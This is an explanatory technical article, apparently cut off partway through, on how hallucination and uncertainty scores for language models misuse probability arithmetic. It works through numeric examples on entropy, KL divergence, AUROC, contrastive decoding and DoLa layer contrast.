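# Mathematical errors in uncertainty and hallucination scores for language models

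## What the scores are made of, and which operations on probabilities are valid

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Some of the text it writes is fluent but false, which is usually called hallucination. People cannot check every answer by hand, so researchers look for a hallucination score, a number that a program can compute along with the answer and that tends to be high when the answer is wrong. Many scores start from the model's own probabilities, on the assumption that a model that spreads its probability over many answers is more likely to be wrong about the one it gives. This idea works fairly often, but in several published scores, the calculations that turn these probabilities into a final number break the rules of probability.

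### From a question to a score

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" The model consistently answered "The Gangster", but the correct answer is "The Kentuckian".

Suppose that each word is one token, that the model has already written "The", and that only three tokens can follow: Gangster, Kentuckian and Stranger. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the numbers below are invented to keep the sums short.) The model first computes a logit for each candidate, a raw number z. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, define it as the dot product of two lists of numbers, one representing the text so far and one representing the candidate token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they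 are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

P(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)), where the sum runs over all tokens y.

The exponentials of the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0 are about 7, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.7 for Gangster, 0.2 for Kentuckian and 0.1 for Stranger. This is a probability distribution, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each possible outcome, that add to 1. Software often divides the logits by a "temperature" before exponentiating. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on Gangster.

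The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If "The" had probability 0.9, "Gangster" 0.7, and the special marker that ends the answer 0.95, the sequence probability would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.60. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, calculates the probability of the two-word text "The best" as 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144, where 0.22 is the probability of the end marker. Without that factor, which is easy to forget, the product is 0.0052, the total probability of all texts that begin with "The best".

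Even with an end marker, valid distributions at each step do not guarantee a valid distribution over whole texts. The same notes describe a model with two symbols, a and b. At the start and after every a, it writes a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. Once it writes b, it never stops. The probabilities at each step add to 1, but the probabilities of all finite texts add to only one third, because the other two thirds belongs to texts that never end.

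To turn a sequence probability into a hallucination score, one can compute 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 or −log 0.60 = 0.51 (logarithms here are natural) and flag the answer if the result exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) instead uses a confidence between 0 and 1 and flags answers that fall below the threshold. In either form, the 0.60 is the chance that the model, run again, would write exactly those words, not the chance that *The Gangster* was Matthau's first film. A model can be consistently wrong, as Gemma was here. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, found that small models varied less when they hallucinated than when they answered correctly, because their wrong answers converged on common misconceptions. Correcting the arithmetic does not remove this gap between what a model is likely to write and what is true.

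Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether a score is any good. They collect answers, grade each as right or wrong, and compute the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each wrong answer is paired with each right one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Bouchard and Chauhan measured an AUROC of 0.88 for the best score based on agreement among sampled answers, and 0.51 for the best score based on asking a model to judge the answer.

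### Entropy, and two ways to compare distributions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of minus log probability, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A distribution that puts all its probability on one token has entropy 0. Entropy over three tokens reaches its maximum, log 3 or about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely.

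The KL divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

For two tokens with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.51. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. KL(P‖Q) gives weight 0.9 to the token that P favours, while KL(Q‖P) gives half its weight to the token whose probability under P is only 0.1. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives probability 0 to a token that has positive probability under P.

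The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

In the example, M is (0.7, 0.3), the two KL terms are 0.116 and 0.087, and their average is 0.10. Swapping P and Q does not change this result. The largest possible value is log 2, about 0.69, which occurs when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

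### Operations that give a distribution again, and operations that do not

Mixing distributions, which means taking a weighted average of them, gives another distribution if the weights are non-negative and add to 1. M above is an example. Conditioning is also valid. It discards some outcomes and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total. Given that the next token is not Gangster, the model's probabilities for Kentuckian and Stranger become 2/3 and 1/3. These are correct as conditional probabilities, and the only mistake is to read them as unconditional ones. It is also valid to multiply two distributions outcome by outcome and then renormalize, which means dividing by the sum. Multiplying P and Q from the last example gives (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.9, 0.1). This fails only if no outcome has positive probability under both distributions.

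Two valid operations can look alike but give different results. Averaging the probabilities of P and Q gives (0.7, 0.3). Averaging their logits and then applying softmax gives (0.75, 0.25), because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Yang and colleagues showed that a model with a single softmax has a mathematical limit on what it can express, and that averaging several sets of probabilities removes this limit while averaging several sets of logits does not.

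Subtracting one probability distribution from another never gives a probability distribution. If P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), then P − Q is (0.4, −0.4). Both lists add to 1, so their difference adds to 0, and some entry must be negative unless P and Q are identical. Applying softmax to the difference gives (0.69, 0.31), but softmax returns a distribution for any list of real numbers, so a result that adds to 1 is no evidence that the earlier steps were valid. Subtracting *log* probabilities does have a clear meaning, because log P(x) − log Q(x) is the log of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Here the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so P makes the first token 1.8 times as likely as Q does. These ratios are useful, but they add to 2 and neither is a probability.

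Raising probabilities to a power also stops them from summing to 1. The square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32, which add to 1.60. Renormalizing restores the sum to exactly 1 and gives the temperature-2 distribution from before. Without that step, later guarantees fail without warning. For example, the KL formula applied to the original three probabilities and their unnormalized square roots gives −0.40, but KL divergence cannot be negative.

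Many commercial interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, and summing −P(x) log P(x) over those tokens alone does not give a valid entropy. For the top two tokens in the example, the sum is 0.57. The true entropy is 0.80, and the entropy given that the token is one of those two, after rescaling their probabilities to 7/9 and 2/9, is 0.53. The partial sum may still rise and fall with the true entropy, but that needs to be checked.

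### The free constant in the logits

Add 100 to each of the three logits in the Matthau example and the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This is shift invariance, and the proof takes one line:

exp(z(x) + c) / Σ exp(z(y) + c) = e^c exp(z(x)) / (e^c Σ exp(z(y))) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)).

Yang and colleagues also prove the converse, that two sets of logits giving the same distribution differ only by a constant, which can vary from context to context. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits, since z(x) − z(y) = log (P(x)/P(y)), but not their overall level. A quantity computed only from these differences does not depend on the constant, whereas the largest logit and the sum of the logits do.

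### Four kinds of fault

It pays to sort the mistakes, because they call for different repairs.

A *meaningless operation* produces a number with no interpretation in terms of probability. One example is reading the −0.4 above as the probability of a token. Such a number may rise when answers are wrong, but its derivation gives no reason to expect this, and renaming the number does not fix the problem.

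A *mislabelled heuristic* is a sensible calculation wrongly called a probability or an entropy. For example, the lowest token probability in the answer "The Gangster" is 0.7, and it would be a mistake to report this as a 70 percent chance that the answer is true. Only the description would need correcting, because the score is still useful for flagging doubtful answers. Bouchard and Chauhan tested it as a confidence score on six sets of questions, and on four of them it beat the other score they computed from token probabilities.

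With a *wrong estimator*, the quantity being estimated is a sound choice, but the formula does not compute it correctly. In psycholinguistics, for example, researchers often need the probability of a word, and many had multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) showed that this is incorrect for the GPT family and other models whose tokens mark where a word begins. If "carpet" consists of the tokens "car" and "pet", the probability of the token "car" includes both the word "car" and the word "carpet". The correct formula multiplies the product of the token probabilities by the probability that a new word starts right after the word, divided by the probability that a new word starts where the word itself does. Correcting two earlier analyses changed the measured quantities by statistically significant amounts but did not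 change the conclusions of either.

The last kind of error is a *code mismatch*, where the released program computes a different formula from the one printed in the paper. For example, the paper might define a sum over the whole vocabulary, while the program sums over only the twenty tokens that an API returned. The experiments then test the program's formula and leave the printed one untested.

### Which faults AUROC can detect

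AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(u) > f(v) exactly when u > v, so replacing every score u by f(u) leaves the AUROC unchanged. Squaring the five scores in the earlier example gives 0.81 and 0.16 for the wrong answers and 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 for the right ones, and the count is still five out of six. So 1 − p and −log p have the same AUROC when p is the sequence probability. Using the wrong logarithm base or omitting a constant factor also has no effect. The same holds for AUARC, which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the common alternatives. AUARC tracks accuracy as the most uncertain answers are removed, and the order of the scores determines which answers are removed first.

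A transformation that differs from answer to answer may not preserve the order of the scores. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making AI applications accountable, gives an example in which ten sampled answers to one question fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The entropy is 0.80, and the paper also gives a normalized value of 0.73, which is 0.80 divided by log 3, the maximum for three groups. If the ten answers to a second question split 5 and 5, their entropy is 0.69, lower than the first question's. But dividing by log 2, the maximum for two groups, gives 1.00, which makes the second question the more uncertain one. Bouchard and Chauhan instead divide by the logarithm of the number of samples, which is the same for every question. This preserves the order, giving 0.35 for the first question and 0.30 for the second.

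Real measurements show this kind of reordering. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the baseline setting, a score labelled SP, evidently sequence probability, had an AUROC of 0.796, while perplexity had 0.752. Perplexity also had the lower AUROC in the other three settings. It uses the same token probabilities but divides the log probability by the answer's length, which changes the ranking of answers because their lengths differ.

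A *decreasing* transformation reverses the order of every pair and turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. *HalluScan* flipped the scores of three of its six methods because they gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones. It correctly noted that this amounts to reporting 1 − AUROC. It also said that the flip has no effect on calibration or on the ranking within a method. Both of those claims are false, because the flip reverses the ranking and changes a 0.9 chance of being a hallucination to 0.1. Also, if researchers choose the direction using the same graded answers they use to compute the AUROC, no method can score below 0.5, even if its theory has failed badly.

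AUROC does not measure calibration. A score is calibrated if, among answers with a score of 0.3, about 30 percent are wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists calibration as a separate family of metrics. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A score can do much better on AUROC than on calibration. With Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, Taparia and colleagues found that the entropy of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.731 and a calibration error of 0.364.

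Calibration error needs a number between 0 and 1, and entropy is not limited to that range, so researchers must choose a conversion. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) rescales the scores so that the most uncertain answer in the test set gets confidence 0 and the least uncertain gets 1. This keeps the order, as the paper notes, but makes each confidence depend on the other answers in the set. If the uncertainty scores run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 becomes a confidence of 0.5. Adding one answer with a score of 2 changes that confidence to 0.75. A stricter test for any number that is supposed to be a probability is a loss that is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution, such as log loss. Gruber (2025) builds on these losses in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*. A heuristic score mislabelled as a probability can do well on AUROC and badly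 on such a loss.

An error that preserves a score's ranking of answers can still change the ranking when that score is combined with others. Users often combine scores, and Bouchard and Chauhan recommend a weighted average of several. Suppose one answer has component scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has 0.9 and 0.05. The plain averages are 0.50 and 0.475, so the first answer ranks higher. If a coding error squares the first component, that component's AUROC stays the same, but the averages become 0.38 and 0.43, and the second answer ranks higher.

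## Contrastive decoding: subtracting one model's predictions from another's

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing each token by comparing two models. A large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model each compute a probability for every possible next token, and the method favours tokens that the expert rates much more likely than the amateur does. The idea is that both models repeat themselves and drift off topic, but the small one does so more, so the comparison should bring out what only the expert has learned. Li and colleagues designed the method to improve open-ended text, not to detect errors, but other researchers have since used the same comparison to reduce hallucination and to rank finished answers. They often describe it as subtracting one model's predictions from the other's, which is accurate for log probabilities but not for the probabilities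 themselves.

### The score and its two formulas

The contrastive score of a token x is

score(x) = log P_E(x) − log P_A(x) = log (P_E(x) / P_A(x)),

where P_E and P_A are the expert's and the amateur's distributions given the text so far. Before comparing tokens, the method applies a plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose expert probability is below a fraction α of the expert's highest probability. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. If the expert's top token has probability 0.5, a token needs at least 0.05 to stay in the running.

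In one example from the contrastive decoding paper, the expert gives high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The contrastive score strongly favours "1961". When people judged coherence, they preferred text from contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often, on average, as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most likely tokens.

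O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, work directly with logits:

s(x) = (1 + β) z_E(x) − β z_A(x).

The number β sets how strongly the amateur counts against a token. Softmax removes the arbitrary constant in each model's logits. What remains is

P(x) ∝ P_E(x) × (P_E(x) / P_A(x))^β,

where ∝ means that dividing by the total gives the probabilities. The expert's distribution is multiplied by a power of the ratio. With β = 0 the expert's distribution comes back unchanged, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the token with the highest ratio, which is also the token that Li and colleagues' score selects.

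The constraint can also be applied to logits. A token passes if its expert logit is at least the largest expert logit plus log α, because the constant cancels again. O'Brien and Lewis prove this in an appendix that contains two slips. One formula has 1/α instead of α. With α = 0.1, it would require a token to be ten times as likely as the most likely token, so it would discard every token. They also treat τ log α, where τ is the expert's temperature, as equivalent to α exp(τ), but exponentiating τ log α gives α to the power τ. Neither slip appears in the program they print, which uses the correct rule and has no expert temperature.

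On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, LLaMA-65B solved 51.0 percent by itself. With a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, it solved 57.7 percent at β = 0.25 but only 44.6 percent at β = 1.

### Likelihoods and their logarithms

In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the score as "the difference between the likelihood" under the two models, but their formula takes the difference between log-likelihoods. An example with three tokens is enough to show how different the two scores are.

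| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Amateur | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expert minus amateur | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Softmax of that difference | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Expert divided by amateur | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Ratio, renormalized | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1 |

Softmax again turns an invalid difference into a valid-looking distribution, and here it ranks the tokens in the same order as the ratio does, but the distribution is much too flat. The ratio makes A 6.25 times as likely as C, whereas softmax of the difference makes A only 1.8 times as likely. Differences between probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their softmax can never make one token more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another. Even if the expert were certain of A and the amateur certain of C, A would get a probability of only 0.67.

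The two calculations can also select different tokens. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 under the expert and 0.4 under the amateur, and another has 0.1 and 0.01. Subtracting probabilities gives 0.2 and 0.09, so the first token is selected. The ratios are 1.5 and 10, so using them selects the second. The "1961" example depends on the ratio, because that token has an expert probability of 0.1 and could never score more than 0.1 by subtracting probabilities, however low its amateur probability.

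The log ratio for a whole text is also the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so a program can score text one token at a time. Differences between probabilities don't add up like this. If the expert gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the amateur gives each 0.2, the token differences add up to 0.6, but the sequence probabilities are 0.25 and 0.04, which differ by 0.21.

Later papers still describe the method loosely. O'Brien and Lewis write of a "weighted difference in likelihood", and Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, use "likelihood difference" for the original method. Both papers calculate with logits or log probabilities, as do *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) when they restate the method. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language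 Models*, surveys 116 works and gives a general formula for many contrastive decoders, also in logarithms. No published score that subtracts raw probabilities has come to light, so the mistake in print seems to be only in the wording. Released code could still subtract raw probabilities. O'Brien and Lewis's listing of the original method computes log(expert_probs) − log(amateur_probs), and without the two calls to log, the program would still run and its output would pass through softmax without an error.

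### Normalizing twice

A related mistake is to normalize values that are already normalized. This can be harmless, depending on whether the program stores probabilities or their logarithms.

Log-softmax returns the logarithms of the softmax probabilities by subtracting log Σ exp(z(y)) from every logit. If the inputs are already log probabilities, that sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so applying log-softmax again changes nothing. Applying softmax to log probabilities returns the probabilities. *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding* (2025) describes "another softmax transformation", which is correct because the method first adjusts the log probabilities to control toxicity. The adjusted values no longer correspond to probabilities that sum to 1, and the second softmax normalizes them.

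Applying softmax to probabilities flattens them. The distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.46, 0.28, 0.25), and with a realistic vocabulary the result is almost uniform. If a model is certain of one token out of 50,000, the second softmax gives that token e / (e + 49,999), or about 0.000054, and each of the others about 0.00002. The entropy, which should be 0, comes out within 0.00002 nats of its maximum of 10.82. A hallucination score based on that entropy would be nearly constant, and in the 16-bit arithmetic that much language-model software uses, it would be exactly constant.

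Anyone who sampled text from such a distribution would notice the error at once, because the output would be gibberish. Two common choices can hide it. Softmax preserves order, so a program that always takes the top token still picks the same one. If a plausibility constraint has already cut the candidates to three, as in the small example, the distribution is only somewhat too flat. As with plain subtraction, there is no documented case of this error in a published hallucination score.

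### Large ratios from tiny probabilities

Taking logarithms makes the score meaningful, but it can still rank tokens badly. Li and colleagues give the example of the token "NetMessage", which makes no sense in the Hawaii text. The expert gives it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Its contrastive score is about 10.6, the highest of any token, because the expert's probability, though tiny, is tens of thousands of times the amateur's. The score can also be too low for an obviously correct token. After "unic", both models give a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so its score is only 0.0006 and bad continuations score higher.

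The plausibility constraint fixes both cases. It excludes "NetMessage", whose probability is far below a tenth of the expert's top probability. After "unic", only one token passes, so that token is chosen regardless of its score. Huang's survey repeats the warning that without such a constraint, a very small reference probability can promote a word that is implausible under the main model.

However, the constraint sets a minimum only for the expert's probability, so the amateur's can still be tiny. Suppose two tokens pass, with expert probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 and amateur probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001. Their expert-to-amateur ratios are 1 and 500, so Li and colleagues' score picks the second token, which the expert considers ten times less likely. In the logit form, that token still wins at β = 0.5 but loses at β = 0.25. The arithmetic is correct, but favoring the plausible token on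 which the two models differ most can be a poor way to choose when both already give the right answer a high probability.

The constraint can also remove a token that should have stayed. Zhang and colleagues studied contrastive decoding for questions about images, where the second set of predictions comes from the same model given a distorted image. They wanted the model to be able to abstain when it could not tell the answer. Across nine models and 875 pairs of candidate tokens, no abstention token passed the constraint when the prompt did not mention abstaining. About a third passed when they applied the constraint to predictions made with an instruction to abstain if necessary. This matters for reducing hallucination because removing "unknown" before the comparison leaves the model with only answers to choose from.

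### Adding contrastive scores over an answer

The contrastive scores of an answer's tokens add up to the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that answer. This total can be useful, but it is not the answer's log probability under any distribution. In the table, token A has a score of log 2.5, or 0.92. Two such tokens in a row total 1.83, and exponentiating that gives 6.25, which cannot be a probability. Dividing A's ratio of 2.5 by the sum of the ratios, 3.9, gives its probability under the contrastive distribution, 0.64. Doing this at both positions and multiplying the results gives the two-token answer a probability of 0.41.

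Leaving out the division can change which answer ranks higher, because the sum of the ratios differs between positions. Suppose that in another context the expert gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the amateur gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The ratios are 2 and 0.33. The first token's ratio of 2 is lower than A's 2.5, but its contrastive probability of 2/2.33, or 0.86, is higher than A's 0.64.

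Raw logits make this worse. O'Brien and Lewis's shorter program returns (1 + β) z_E − β z_A without first converting the logits to log probabilities. That is fine for choosing the next token, but a sum of these values over a whole answer would include each model's arbitrary constant at every position, and those constants would differ between answers.

An unnormalized contrastive score is not a log probability, but it can still be a workable heuristic for ranking. O'Brien and Lewis used a contrastive objective to rank the options in multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 84.2 to 88.0 percent. Its average over all eight tests rose from 72.4 to 73.5, a gain of 1.1 points. The paper prints the second average as 74.9, which would make the gain 2.5 points, but that figure matches the individual results only if MMLU, one of the harder tests, is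 left out.

The ratio was poor at detecting wrong answers in the one direct comparison. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) ranked 100 sampled answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, using two versions of Qwen3-1.7B. For the instruction-tuned version, the "expert" was the model with a reasoning trace in its prompt, and the "amateur" was the same model without one. They divided the answer's probability under the expert by its probability under the amateur, and correctly called the result a ratio. Of the four kinds of score they tried, it was the worst at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and the model's own verdict when asked to check the answer was the best. For the other version, they had to build the expert from a specially written analysis of the problem, and the contrastive score did even worse. This is one small model on one test, but the result is consistent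 with what the ratio measures. A reasoning trace can make a wrong answer much more likely, because the trace may contain the mistake.

### A constant that does not cancel

Subtracting logits is safe only if every token at that step gets the same treatment afterwards. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, document what happens when this fails. Their method is not a hallucination score. It shortens the reasoning that a large model writes before answering, which often includes checking the same result again and again. A small model processes the large model's reasoning twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The method then samples the next token from the logits

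z(x) = z_M(x) + a (z_B(x) − z_V(x)),

where M is the large model, B and V are the small model's brief and verbose versions, and a = 5. With Qwen3-32B as the large model, this removed 31 percent of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

Each set of logits equals the log probabilities plus a constant, so the difference z_B − z_V contains a leftover constant Δ, the brief version's constant minus the verbose one's. Normally softmax would remove it. But Luo and Chen want the large model to decide when to stop, so after the addition they put back its original logits for two tokens, the one that ends the reasoning and the one that ends the text. Those two tokens lose the term aΔ while all the others keep it. At sampling temperature T, their odds against every other token are therefore multiplied by

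exp(−aΔ / T).

With a = 5 and T = 0.6, the multiplier a/T is 8.3. Adding 0.1 to every logit of the brief version would therefore multiply the odds of stopping by 0.43, even though it would not change that version's probabilities.

Luo and Chen report all this in an appendix, with measurements at 42,076 positions in the reasoning for six competition problems. Δ had a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The resulting factor had a median of 1.33 and lay between 0.54 and 3.58 at 90% of positions. The arbitrary way the small model scales its logits therefore raised the odds of stopping by a third at a typical position, and more than tripled them at some positions.

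This could have explained the shorter reasoning, so they tested it with a control. The control randomly shuffles the values of z_B − z_V among the large model's likely tokens and puts back the same two logits. This keeps the leftover constant but removes the small model's preferences between tokens. Reasoning length changed by 1 percent overall with the control, compared with 31 percent with the real method. The constant alone evidently does not shorten the reasoning, but the control does not show how much it adds when combined with the small model's preferences. The constant is easy to remove. If the program converts z_B and z_V to log probabilities before subtracting them, Δ is 0 and the two restored tokens are neither favored nor penalized.

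### Contrast as extrapolation to a larger model

Even if the formula is a sound ratio, it is unclear why favouring tokens with a high ratio should improve text. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the method predicts what an even larger model would write. The expert and amateur usually come from the same family and share training data, so they differ mainly in size. If a token's logit rises from the small model to the large one, it would probably rise further in an even larger one.

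They write the method as z_E − z_A / T, where T is the amateur's temperature, and prove a theorem with two assumptions. T must be greater than 1, and each token's logit must change linearly with the logarithm of model size. The result is then (1 − 1/T) times the logits of a hypothetical model with

size = (s_E^T / s_A)^(1/(T − 1)),

where s_E and s_A are the sizes of the expert and the amateur. For a 6.9-billion-parameter expert, a 70-million-parameter amateur and T = 2, that is a model of about 680 billion parameters.

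In O'Brien and Lewis's version, T is (1 + β)/β, which is always greater than 1, and the formula reduces to s_E × (s_E / s_A)^β. With their usual setting of β = 0.5 and models of 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives about 430 billion parameters.

The theorem does not cover the original experiments, in which Li and colleagues used an amateur temperature of 1.0 for one family of models and 0.5 for the other. At 1.0, the hypothetical size is infinite. At 0.5, the factor 1 − 1/T is −1, and the same algebra gives the *negated* logits of a model of size s_A² / s_E. For GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-2 small (100 million), the method would favour the plausible tokens that a model of about 7 million parameters rates lowest. This can reasonably be described as avoiding a small model's faults, but not as extrapolating to a larger model.

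Linearity is also only an approximation, and O'Brien and Lewis's results show cases where it fails. According to the formula, contrastive decoding at β = 1 should imitate a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but its accuracy on GSM8K was lower than that of the 65-billion-parameter expert alone. With a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur and β = 0.5, it should have imitated a model with about 200 billion parameters, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 51.0 to 49.9 percent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption often fails and suggest that this is why different tasks need different temperatures.

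Their account best explains a failure they call "obvious blindness". In their example, both models favor "Bees", the clearest answer to a question, but only the expert gives "Invertebrates" a meaningful probability. The logit for "Invertebrates" therefore rises steeply with model size, and linear extrapolation puts it above "Bees". This is the same situation as the two tokens with ratios of 1 and 500. Chang and colleagues note that discarding unlikely tokens reduces the problem without solving it, and that a stricter cutoff would make the text less varied.

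Obvious blindness may help explain why contrastive decoding slightly reduced LLaMA-65B's accuracy on two tests of factual recall, from 60.0 to 57.8 percent on OpenBookQA and from 72.2 to 69.9 percent on TriviaQA. O'Brien and Lewis found that about half of a sample of TriviaQA answers marked wrong were correct, but after a rough adjustment for this, the loss was still about two points.

As an alternative, Chang and colleagues use several models of different sizes to extrapolate each token's probability, which cannot exceed 1, rather than its logit, which has no limit. They then retrain the amateur to reproduce the result, so that generating text takes no more computation than before. With Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, the method predicted the text of two test sets better than Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model did.

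### A claim about mutual information

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, offer a different interpretation. They replace the two models with two prompts to one model. A positive prompt asks for some behaviour, such as answering from a supplied passage, and a negative prompt asks for the opposite. The score is

log P₊(x) − γ log P₋(x),

with a plausibility constraint on P₊. Although they write of subtracting one distribution from the other, the formula correctly uses logarithms. They then call the operation "mathematically equivalent to maximizing the mutual information" between the token and the positive prompt, while minimizing the influence of the negative one. They give no derivation alongside the claim, and as a general statement it is false.

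Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another, on average over all their possible values. A single token cannot maximize an average, so the relevant quantity must be the pointwise version,

log (P(x | positive prompt) / P(x)).

Here P(x) is the token's marginal probability, which is its average probability over all the prompts that might have been used, weighted by how likely each prompt is. Bi and colleagues instead divide by the token's probability under the negative prompt, raised to the power γ.

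Suppose the positive and negative prompts are the only two, are equally likely, and give the token probabilities P₊ = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and P₋ = (0.6, 0.02, 0.38). The marginal is (0.6, 0.06, 0.34), and the pointwise mutual information between each token and the positive prompt is 0 for the first token, 0.51 for the second and −0.13 for the third. Pointwise mutual information therefore ranks the second token highest, whereas Bi and colleagues' score with γ = 0.5 ranks the first highest.

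The claim is closer to the truth when γ = 1. If there are only two prompts, P₊(x)/P(x) rises whenever P₊(x)/P₋(x) does, so both quantities rank the tokens the same way. Their values still differ. The second token's contrastive score is log 5, or 1.61, whereas the pointwise mutual information in this setting cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69.

Li and colleagues had correctly made a narrower claim, that the score is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and continuation if the expert and amateur are the same model and the amateur is not given the prompt. In that case, the denominator is the model's own estimate of the continuation's marginal probability.

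PromptCD is therefore a mislabelled heuristic, but the wrong label does not affect its results. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 33.7 to 42.6 percent.

There is also a correct statement of what a contrastive score optimizes. Zhang and colleagues show that their decoding rule gives the best possible distribution for a particular trade-off, and O'Brien and Lewis's formula is a special case. Among all distributions P over the tokens that pass the constraint, it maximizes

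β × (average of log (P_E(x) / P_A(x)) under P) − KL(P‖P_E),

with P_E renormalized over those tokens in the KL term. The first part rewards tokens that the expert makes more likely than the amateur does, and the second penalizes moving away from the expert. This holds whatever the second distribution is, so long as it gives every remaining token some probability, and it does not require that distribution to be a marginal.

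## DoLa: a divergence computed in the wrong direction

Contrastive decoding normally needs a second, weaker model for comparison. *DoLa* (Decoding by Contrasting Layers; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's own earlier layers instead. A language model passes text through a series of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B), each of which revises a list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally only the last hidden state goes to the output head, the part of the model that computes logits. But the head accepts the hidden state of any layer, so it can also compute what the model would have predicted if it had stopped early. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one.

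Chuang and colleagues use the capital of Washington State as an example. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the higher layers, so comparing the layers favors it.

### How DoLa chooses a layer

DoLa uses the contrastive score from the previous section, with the final layer as the expert and an early layer as the amateur. It also uses the same plausibility constraint, with α = 0.1. DoLa adds a rule for choosing the early layer at each token. It picks the candidate layer whose distribution has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final layer's. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one block of the stack, such as layers 0 to 14 or 16 to 30 of LLaMA-7B, and DoLa uses a validation set to choose the block.

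Chuang and colleagues reason that if the model's prediction changes sharply after some layer, the later layers have probably added factual knowledge. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, in 1986, the divergence for the name and the year stayed high into the upper layers. For words such as "was" and "the", it was already very small in the middle layers.

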